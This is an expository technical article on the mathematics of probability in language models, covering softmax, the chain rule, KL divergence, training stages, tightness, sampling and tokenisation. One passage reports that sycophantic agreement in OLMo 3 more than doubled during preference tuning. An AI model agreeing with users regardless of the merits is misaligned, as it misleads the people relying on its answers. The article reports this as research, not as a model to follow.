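# The mathematics of probability over text sequences in language models

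## Tokens, probabilities and the stages of training

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Today the model is almost always a large neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters (billions of numbers, written as θ) so that some texts become more probable and others less.

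Decades before neural language models, Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, modelled English as a process that emits symbols one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. His sample in which each word depended only on the previous one began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Using more preceding words would have taken enormous labour by hand. Current networks can use far more. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report, describes a model meant to run on a user's own device with a context window of about 128,000 tokens.

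### Tokens, prompts and responses

Those units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. The finite set of all tokens is the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Muse Glimmer's has 202,048, of which 2,048 are special tokens that serve as markers rather than ordinary text.

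The prompt, x, is the text that a user supplies, and the response, y, is the sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … that the model returns. A special end token, often written EOS, closes the response. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) criticize many authors for leaving this token out of their formulas. The formulas need it to distinguish "Yes" as a complete answer from "Yes" as the start of a longer answer, which are different events.

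In a chat product, the prompt contains more than the user's words. A chat template turns the whole conversation into one token sequence, with special tokens marking who wrote each message, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The template also determines which token counts as the end token. In Lambert's main example, it is the marker that closes each message.

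### From scores to probabilities

At each step the network has a context, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists. It turns the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and takes the inner product of that vector with another vector stored for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. If token i has logit zᵢ, then

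probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens the calculation fits in a small table:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| No | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Maybe | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The logit for "Yes" is one higher than the logit for "No", so "Yes" is e ≈ 2.718 times as probable, whatever the third logit is.

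The probabilities must also sum to 1, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Suppose training raises the logit of "Maybe" from 0 to 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The sum of the exponentials becomes 12.826, and the probability of "Yes" drops from 0.665 to 0.576. Because an exponential is always positive, no token with a finite logit gets a probability of exactly zero.

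Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing all logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.867, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.506. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, unless there is a tie. For this reason, Cotterell and colleagues think "soft argmax" would have been a more sensible name for the softmax. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) use "softargmax" in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. The function comes from nineteenth-century physics, where Boltzmann used it to turn energies into probabilities.

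### Conditional probability, expectation and logarithms

The vertical bar in π(y|x) means "given". The conditional probability of b given a is the probability of both divided by the probability of a, so p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b|a). For example, a toy model answers a prompt with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4). It then adds "indeed" with probability 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", and otherwise stops. The probability of "Yes indeed" is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Continuing the multiplication through the end token gives the probability of a response of any length.

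An expectation is an average weighted by probability. For a function f that attaches a number to each response,

E_{y∼p}[f(y)] = Σ_y p(y) f(y).

If f is 1 for responses that contain "indeed" and 0 for all others, its expectation under the toy model is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. The weights come from the distribution given in the subscript y∼p, so changing that distribution can change the expectation even when f stays the same.

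The product of many probabilities quickly becomes too small to work with. A thousand tokens with probability one half each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Taking logarithms avoids this because log(ab) = log a + log b, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The sum for the thousand tokens is about −693. For "Yes indeed" it is log 0.6 + log 0.3 = −0.511 − 1.204 = −1.715, which is log 0.18. Probabilities never exceed one, so their logarithms are never positive, and a log probability closer to zero means a more probable text. Natural logarithms give values in nats and base-2 logarithms give them in bits, with one bit equal to about 0.693 nats.

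### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The quantity −log p(y) measures how surprising an outcome is: near zero for something almost certain, large for something rare. Its expectation is the entropy,

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y).

Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The toy model's choice between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of 0.673 nats, just short of the two-outcome maximum of log 2 = 0.693. A 0.9 to 0.1 split has an entropy of only 0.325 nats. In his later paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated that literary English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, accounting for dependence across up to 100 letters, compared with 4.7 bits per letter if all 26 letters were equally likely.

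Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. Outcomes still come from p, but q supplies the surprise:

H(p, q) = −Σ_y p(y) log q(y).

The KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, is the excess of cross-entropy over entropy. In the form that Hazewinkel, in *Kullback-Leibler information*, gives for discrete distributions, it is the average under p of the difference between two natural logarithms:

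KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p).

Let p be the toy model's opening choice, with 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.4 on "No", and let q put 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two words. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311,

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226.

Each line has a negative term, yet both totals come out positive. This always happens, and the general statement is Gibbs' inequality: KL(p‖q) ≥ 0, with equality only when p and q are identical. The proof takes one line. For any positive t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(y)/p(y) and average under p over the outcomes to which p gives some probability:

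−KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ_y p(y) (q(y)/p(y) − 1) = Σ_y q(y) − Σ_y p(y) ≤ 0.

The two totals also differ, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. KL weights each disagreement by the outcome's probability under the first distribution. Under p, "No" comes up four times in ten, and q makes it four times too rare, which adds a lot to KL(p‖q). The same disagreement has less weight in KL(q‖p) because "No" is rare under q. If q gives "No" zero probability, KL(p‖q) is infinite, while KL(q‖p) is only log(1/0.6), or about 0.511.

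In language model training, "reverse KL" usually means the KL divergence with the trained model as the first argument, and "forward KL" means the one with the data or some target distribution first. But Zeng and colleagues call the version with the trained model first "forward", so it is safer to go by the formula than the name.

### The stages of training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

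Pretraining starts from random parameters and a huge collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 according to Zeng and colleagues. It raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it in the same document, which is maximum likelihood applied to text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. Some developers change the training target. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes pretraining by distillation, in which the model learns from the logits of another model, the teacher. In the standard version, the teacher's whole next-token distribution replaces p in the cross-entropy, whereas in ordinary pretraining p puts all its weight on the token that came next.

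Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt tokens, as Lambert notes. This stage therefore increases π(y|x), the probability of the demonstrated response given the prompt, rather than the probability of the prompt itself.

Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judgement about which response is better. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a request for help answering a professor's email about a late assignment, where the better response is a polite apology and the worse one is "Just say you were busy". The training signal now concerns the probability of one whole response relative to another. A developer can first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score r(x, y) for a whole response, and then train the language model to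 produce responses that score highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces responses, and a reward model or a program that checks the answer scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. When a program does the scoring, for instance by running tests on code, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

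Two openly documented model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, follow this order closely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes both as going through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used roughly a million demonstrations for the first stage, a million preference pairs for the second and ten thousand prompts for the third. But the order is a convention, and DeepSeek R1 departed from it by returning to supervised fine-tuning after a large round of reinforcement learning. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and merging them by distillation at the end.

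### Why a language model is also a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for every available action in each situation, or state. A language model is a policy in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the softmax output is the distribution over actions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats "model" and "policy" as interchangeable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no separate policy network is needed. Training only has to adjust the model's existing weights. The whole response can also be treated as a single action, so π_θ(y|x) is a policy too.

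Reinforcement-learning terms came into language-model training with work such as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). This paper initialised a policy π to an existing language model ρ, then trained π against a learned reward, with a penalty β KL(π, ρ) to keep π from drifting too far from ρ. The frozen original is now called the reference model, π_ref. It is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes, and also the starting point for optimisation.

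*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) points out that training changes which contexts the model reaches as well as what it does in them. This is easier to see when we treat the model as a policy than when we look at one token at a time. If training raises the toy model's probability of opening with "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, but leaves the probability of "indeed" unchanged after "Yes" (0.3) and after "No" (0.5), the share of responses containing "indeed" falls from 0.38 to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32.

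Side effects of this kind also occur in real models, though their causes are harder to trace. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user regardless of the merits) more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO loss has no term for agreement. It is computed from the log-probabilities of two whole responses to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected, which share a total probability of 1 with every other possible response to that prompt. How, then, does a training objective change the probabilities of whole responses, both in the training data and outside it?

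## From next-token probabilities to the probability of a whole response

A network outputs one next-token distribution at a time, but preference-based objectives use π(y|x), the probability of a whole response. The chain rule of probability connects the two. For a response of T tokens, counting the end token as the last,

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The logarithm of π(y|x) is the sequence log-probability.

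### The chain rule

To prove the formula, let P(y₁…y_t) be the probability that the response begins with the tokens y₁…y_t. By the definition of conditional probability, each factor is a ratio of two such numbers, so the product equals

P(y₁)/1 × P(y₁y₂)/P(y₁) × … × P(y₁…y_T)/P(y₁…y_{T−1}).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator (this is called telescoping), leaving only P(y₁…y_T). Since y_T is the end token, this is the probability of the finished response.

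The proof uses no facts about language or neural networks, so it holds for any distribution over finite sequences, including one in which the opening word depends on how the sentence will end. Blondel and colleagues state the result as a two-way correspondence, in which summing and dividing sequence probabilities gives the next-token probabilities, and multiplying those recovers the sequence probabilities. The left-to-right order doesn't restrict the distribution, because the same proof works from the last token to the first. The network, however, cannot match every distribution, because its context window and number of parameters are finite.

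Sampling is exact for the same reason. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that drawing the first token, then the second given the first, and so on yields a draw from the distribution over whole responses.

### The four-response example

The toy model that answers "Yes" or "No" has exactly four possible responses if it always stops after "indeed". Their probabilities are:

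| Response | Product of token probabilities | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.868 |
| Yes indeed | 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.18 | −1.715 |
| No | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| No indeed | 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.20 | −1.609 |

The last factor in each row belongs to the end token, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

We can also compute the probability of "Yes indeed" starting from the last word. A response ends in "indeed" with probability 0.38, and 0.18/0.38 ≈ 0.474 of those responses open with "Yes". Multiplying 0.38 by 0.474 gives 0.18 again.

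### Prefixes and finished responses

The probability that a response starts with "Yes" is 0.60. This is a prefix probability, the sum of 0.42 for "Yes" as the complete response and 0.18 for longer responses that start with "Yes". *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, proves that if generation ends with probability one, any prefix's probability is the total probability of all finished responses that begin with it.

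Dividing 0.42 by 0.60 gives 0.7, the probability of the end token after "Yes". This is the probability that the response contains nothing more, given that it starts with "Yes".

Prefix probabilities do not add up to 1, because the events overlap. "Yes" and "Yes indeed" as prefixes both count the response "Yes indeed". The distinction matters in practice when a program cuts off a response at a length limit. The text it returns has no end token, so adding up its token log-probabilities gives the log-probability of a prefix. For "Yes" that would be −0.511 instead of −0.868. (Both numbers also refer to one particular token sequence, and other token sequences may spell the same text.)

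### Tightness

So far the probabilities of all finite responses have added up to 1. Next-token rules don't guarantee this, even when the probabilities at each step add up to 1. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, the coin lands on heads forever. After tails, each further step either ends the sequence or gives another tails, with equal probability. All the finite sequences together have probability one half, and the infinite sequence of heads has the other half. A model is tight if it loses no probability to infinite sequences.

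A positive probability of stopping at every step is not enough for tightness, and it is not necessary either. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, note that a model which stops with probability 0.1 at even steps and never at odd steps is tight. What counts is how fast the stopping probabilities shrink. Let s_t be the probability of stopping at step t, given that the response has not stopped before, averaged over all the unfinished prefixes of that length. The probability that the response is still going after T steps is

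(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T).

The model is tight exactly when some s_t equals 1 or the sum s₁ + s₂ + … is infinite. Du and colleagues present this theorem and credit it to earlier work by Meister and colleagues.

Since 1 − s ≤ exp(−s), the product is at most exp(−(s₁ + … + s_T)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other direction, suppose that the sum is finite and no s_t equals 1. Then the terms from some step onwards add up to less than one half, so a response that reaches that step has a less than even chance of ever stopping. It reaches that step with positive probability because the product up to that point has finitely many factors, none of them zero.

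Two cases show how fine the line is. If the stopping probability at step t is 1/(t+1)², each factor is

1 − 1/(t+1)² = t(t+2)/(t+1)²,

and the product telescopes to (T+2)/(2(T+1)). This approaches 1/2, so half the probability never stops. If the stopping probability is 1/(t+1), each factor is t/(t+1), and the product is 1/(T+1), which approaches zero. After 1,000 steps, 50.05% of responses are still going in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Even in the second case the average length is infinite, since it is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … . Tightness promises that every response ends, but not that it ends soon.

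Du and colleagues built small recurrent networks that show both kinds of behaviour. These networks read a text one token at a time and carry a vector of numbers forward. One has a stopping probability of 1/(t+1) and is tight. Another uses the ReLU function, which has no upper limit on its output, so the carried number can keep growing by one at each step. Its stopping probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting from t = 0. This is always positive but shrinks so fast that the network stops only about 70% of the time.

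Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cannot give positive probability to responses that never end. In Du and colleagues' proof, the vectors entering the first layer come from a bounded set, because the vocabulary is finite and the vectors that encode position are bounded. Attention outputs weighted averages of its inputs, and an average cannot leave the ball that contains them, however long the text. The other operations are continuous, so they map closed, bounded sets to closed, bounded sets. After a fixed number of layers, the final vectors therefore stay within bounds that do not depend on length. The softmax then gives the end token at least some fixed probability ε > 0 at every step, so the chance of continuing for T steps is at most (1 − ε)^T, which goes to zero as T grows. Recurrent networks with a bounded activation function also end with probability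 1, for a similar reason.

The proof depends on the softmax, so it doesn't cover replacements that can give a token zero probability. Also, ε can be very small. If the end token's probability is always at least one in a billion, the response will end with probability 1, but its average length can be as high as a billion tokens.

The sampling program can also remove the guarantee that generation stops. Many programs discard improbable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable. Programs do this because implausible tokens are otherwise likely to appear in a long response. In an example from Aboulalaâ, if such tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a response of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one. But Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that such a rule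 may discard the end token at every step, and then generation never stops.

Setting a maximum length makes the set of responses finite and ensures that their probabilities add up to 1. Blondel and colleagues do this by setting the logit of every token except the end token to minus infinity at the last allowed position, which forces the end token there. The limit also changes the distribution. If the toy model may use only two tokens, including the end token, "Yes" has probability 0.60 instead of 0.42, because the 0.18 that belonged to "Yes indeed" is added to it.

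### Normalising each token or the whole sequence

An autoregressive model generates each token from those before it and normalises at every step with the softmax. Another method gives every complete response a non-negative weight and divides by the sum of all the weights, the partition function Z(x). By the chain rule, the two methods can express the same distributions, but the second takes far more computation because, with a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10⁵¹ sequences of just ten tokens. Converting whole-sequence weights into next-token probabilities requires summing over all possible continuations, which the soft Bellman recursion does step by step.

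Temperature shows why the place of normalisation matters. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each token probability and renormalises at that step. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalising once may look like the same operation, but it gives different numbers:

| Response | Original | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole responses squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.420 | 0.585 | 0.611 |
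| Yes indeed | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| No | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| No indeed | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| First token "Yes" | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.723 |

Applying temperature at the first token squares the two token probabilities, giving 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the more likely token gets probability 0.36/0.52 = 0.692. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives totals of 0.42² + 0.18² = 0.2088 and 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08, so the same token gets 0.2088/0.2888 = 0.723. The results differ because the first method adds the probabilities of responses that share a first token before squaring, while the second squares them before adding. "No" gets a smaller share under the second method because its probability is split evenly between two responses, and an even split gives the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The two methods agree after the first token because the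 second choice is the last real one.

The ranking of two tokens can even reverse. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.4 and a single possible continuation, while another has probability 0.6 spread evenly over three continuations. Applying temperature 0.5 to each token separately squares its probability and renormalizes, so the first token has probability 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. If we square the probabilities of whole sequences instead, the first token has weight 0.16 and the second has weight 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the first token has probability 0.16/0.28 = 0.57. A later paper on this kind of sampling, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for sequences of two tokens.

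Karan and Du (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two methods differ in general and asked whether the whole-sequence version helps a model to reason. Their target was the power distribution, proportional to p(y|x)^α, with α = 4. Nobody can compute its partition function for long responses, so they used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The algorithm starts with a draft, picks a random position and regenerates everything from there on. It accepts the new draft with probability

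min{1, [p(new)⁴ q(old|new)] / [p(old)⁴ q(new|old)]},

where q is the probability of proposing one draft from the other. The partition function cancels. Karan and Du proposed changes with the same model at temperature 0.25. They built responses in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072, with ten such steps after each block.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained with an emphasis on mathematics, they reported these accuracies:

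| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model on mathematics problems. Power sampling came close to it on two of the tests and beat it on programming, without changing the model's weights. But low temperature alone accounts for at least two thirds of the gain over ordinary sampling on each test, and working with whole sequences adds only about four to six points. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, cut the time by a factor of up to 12.6 by concentrating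 the changes where the next token is most uncertain, and reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the same model.

Karan and Du's method does not always improve accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and below the 11.1% from always taking the most probable token. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most probable token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable, so a sampler that favours probable sequences may produce more of it.

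### The most probable response and the typical response

Long responses have tiny probabilities even when each token is a reasonable choice. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose most probable next word always has probability 0.45. Choosing the most probable word at each of seven steps gives a text with probability 0.45⁷ ≈ 0.0037, or about one draw in 270 (the paper prints 0.0023, an arithmetic slip). At 100 words, the probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so a user would never see this text, even though no other text of that length is more probable.

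Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and we toss it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027, so the tosses will nearly always include some tails. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 0.13.

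For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the log-probability of all heads is −10.5. For a sequence with ten tails it is −32.5, which is 100 times minus the entropy of a single toss, 0.325 nats. In long sequences of independent draws, nearly all the probability belongs to sequences whose log-probability per draw is close to minus the entropy of one draw. These sequences are called the typical set. Tokens in a text are not independent, so extending the result to a single long response takes further assumptions. Tan and colleagues avoid these assumptions by considering many responses drawn independently from the same model. The average log-probability of N such responses differs from minus the entropy of the response distribution by ε or more with probability at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of one response's log-probability.

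Finding the most probable response is a separate problem from sampling. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, may not find that response. In the example with openings of probability 0.4 and 0.6, greedy decoding picks the 0.6 opening and ends with a sequence of probability 0.2, missing the one with probability 0.4. An exact search is possible because adding tokens to a prefix never raises its probability. Once the search has found a finished response, it can drop every prefix that is less probable than that response. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) used this method on several models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

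*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable response from LLaMA-7B was empty for about 70% of 1,000 prompts. If the end token has probability 0.001 at the start, the empty response also has probability 0.001, while a particular 50-token response with probability 0.5 per token has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵. The empty response can be the most probable because its probability has only one factor, while the probability of sensible answers is spread over an enormous number of wordings. Dividing log-probabilities by length is a common remedy, but it has side effects. Length was also not the only problem, since with the empty response blocked, the most probable output was the string "\end{code}" for 17.2% of prompts.

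High probability is still some evidence of quality over much of the range; otherwise, low temperatures would not help. Tan and colleagues cite several studies in which human ratings of a text rise with its probability up to a point and then fall. Meister and colleagues found that the turning point lay near the entropy of human-written text.

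## The probability of a text and the probability of one tokenisation

A person who rates a response reads text, but the model's probabilities belong to token sequences, and several sequences can spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary that contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be one token, two tokens (ca|b or c|ab) or three (c|a|b). A model that produces any of these four sequences has written "cab", so

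p(text) = Σ p(token sequence),

where the sum runs over every sequence that spells the text, and the chain rule supplies each term. Researchers call this marginalising over tokenisations.

A text of n characters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenisations. Real vocabularies contain only some of the possible pieces, but the number of tokenisations still grows exponentially with n. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenise their own abstract with the vocabulary of Llama 2.

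### The canonical tokenisation

Ordinary training uses only one of these sequences. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (one for an English letter, usually three for a Chinese character) and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. The same text always gives the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenisation. This need not be the split a person would choose. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T|hing, although Th|ing is also available. A sequence is canonical if decoding it to text and tokenising that text again gives the same sequence.

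The softmax gives every token some probability, so the non-canonical token sequences for a text get some too, though usually very little. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) count 78 tokenisations of "Hello, world" under GPT-2. Nearly all the probability goes to the canonical one, which has three tokens: "Hello", the comma, and "world" with its leading space. It is about 44,000 times as probable as the next most probable one, which splits "Hello" into "Hell" and "o".

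The canonical tokenisation of a rare word can have very little of the word's total probability. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenisation, Hyp|nop|atu|rist, has only 0.0004 of the total, while Hyp|no|patu|rist has 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical tokenisation would underestimate the word's log-probability by about 7.8 nats.

### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

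Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. This class contains counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false settings of a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. The proof turns a formula into a string and a language model, with different ways of cutting the string standing for different settings of the variables. The number of settings that make the formula true can then be calculated from the string's total probability. A fast way to compute the sum would therefore also give a fast way to count solutions, but none is known. Even deciding whether any tokenisation has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

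The difficulty arises because a transformer's probability for the next token depends on how all the earlier text was split into tokens. If each token depended only on the one before it, a program could go through the string from left to right and keep one running total for each possible last token. In a transformer, two tokenisations that end in the same token can give different probabilities for what follows, so they cannot share a total. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and does not rule out good estimates on ordinary text.

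### Estimating the sum by sampling

Suppose the toy model's tokenizer treats "indeed" as one token, but its vocabulary also contains "in" and "deed", and a tenth of the probability of "indeed" goes to the two-piece version. The text "Yes indeed" still has probability 0.18, made up of 0.162 for the canonical sequence Yes|indeed and 0.018 for Yes|in|deed. Real models usually give the two-piece version a much smaller share.

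Importance sampling draws tokenisations T from some convenient distribution Q, called the proposal, and averages the ratio p(T)/Q(T). The average is right in expectation because

Σ_T Q(T) × p(T)/Q(T) = Σ_T p(T),

provided that Q can produce every tokenisation. If Q picks each version of "Yes indeed" half the time, the ratios are 0.324 and 0.036, and their average is 0.18. If Q picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, both ratios equal 0.18, and a single draw gives the exact answer. The best proposal therefore matches the model's own preferences among the tokenisations.

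Chirkova and colleagues approximated that ideal proposal one block at a time, where a block is roughly a word. For each block their program listed up to 128 tokenisations, scored them with the model given the tokens already chosen, rescaled the scores to add up to 1, and drew one. They took 30 such draws for each passage of 800 tokens. Some of their results, in bits per character (the negative base-2 log-probability divided by the number of characters), were:

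| Text | Model | Canonical only | Summed (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |
| Twitter | GPT-2 | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% |
| Speech transcripts | GPT-2 | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |

They summarise the gap as no larger than 0.5% in most cases, which slightly overstates how often it is that small. Of their 16 combinations of model and text, eight have gaps below 0.5%, two are just above it, and the other six are between 0.98% and 1.99%. The true gaps are probably a little larger, because the program leaves out some tokenisations. Long, rare words account for at least part of the gap. On Wikipedia text, the proposal gave the canonical tokenisation a probability above 0.999 for 90% of blocks, but below one half for a few, such as "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine".

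A small percentage difference in log-probability can be a large factor in probability. The Wikipedia gap of 0.005 bits per character adds up to 15 bits over 3,000 characters, which makes the text about 33,000 times as probable as its canonical tokenisation. The canonical tokenisation's share of the probability multiplies across words, so a share of 0.999 for each word becomes 0.37 over a thousand words. This is consistent with what Geh and colleagues found. The canonical tokenisation had most of the probability for most of the strings they scored, but longer texts sampled from the models were more likely to contain a non-canonical piece, especially in code and in languages other than English.

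### Canonical scores add up to less than one

If we score every text by its canonical tokenisation alone, the probability of all other sequences goes missing. In the toy model the four scores add up to 0.962:

| Response | Canonical only | Sum over tokenisations | Conditioned on canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.437 |
| Yes indeed | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.168 |
| No | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
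| No indeed | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.187 |
| Total | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The middle column describes the texts that the model actually produces. The last column belongs to a different model, one of two repairs that Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. It keeps only canonical sequences and divides their probabilities by Z, the probability that a sampled sequence is canonical (here 0.962). If p* is the distribution of the training data, p the original model and g the repaired one, then every sequence in the data is canonical, and log g exceeds log p by −log Z on each of them. So

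KL(p*‖p) − KL(p*‖g) = −log Z,

which is never negative. In the toy model it is 0.039 nats.

A program can sample from g by drawing from p and discarding every non-canonical result, which takes 1/Z draws on average. A faster method forbids, at each step, any token that would make the sequence non-canonical, but this changes the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. For example, if the model draws "deed" after "Yes" and "in", the exact method discards the sequence and starts again. The faster method cannot draw "deed", so it continues with something else, perhaps "Yes in fact".

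Exact conditioning reduced the estimated bits per string for Llama 3.1 8B by 1.4, from 161.5 to 160.1 on newspaper text and from 248.2 to 246.8 on Wikipedia text. Across all the models tested, the reductions were about 1% or less. But a reduction of 1.4 bits implies that Z is about 0.38, so well over half of the complete texts that Llama 3.1 8B generates from scratch contain at least one non-canonical piece.

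The second repair builds the ban into the model and then fine-tunes it, so the parameters no longer have to encode which sequences are canonical. Vieira, Liu and colleagues tried this with two small GPT-2 models. Fine-tuning itself took the smaller model from 201.4 to about 143.7 bits per string on newspaper text, and the ban never added more than 0.3 bits to that improvement. The researchers suggest that training with the ban from the start might do better.

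### From token probabilities to characters and bytes

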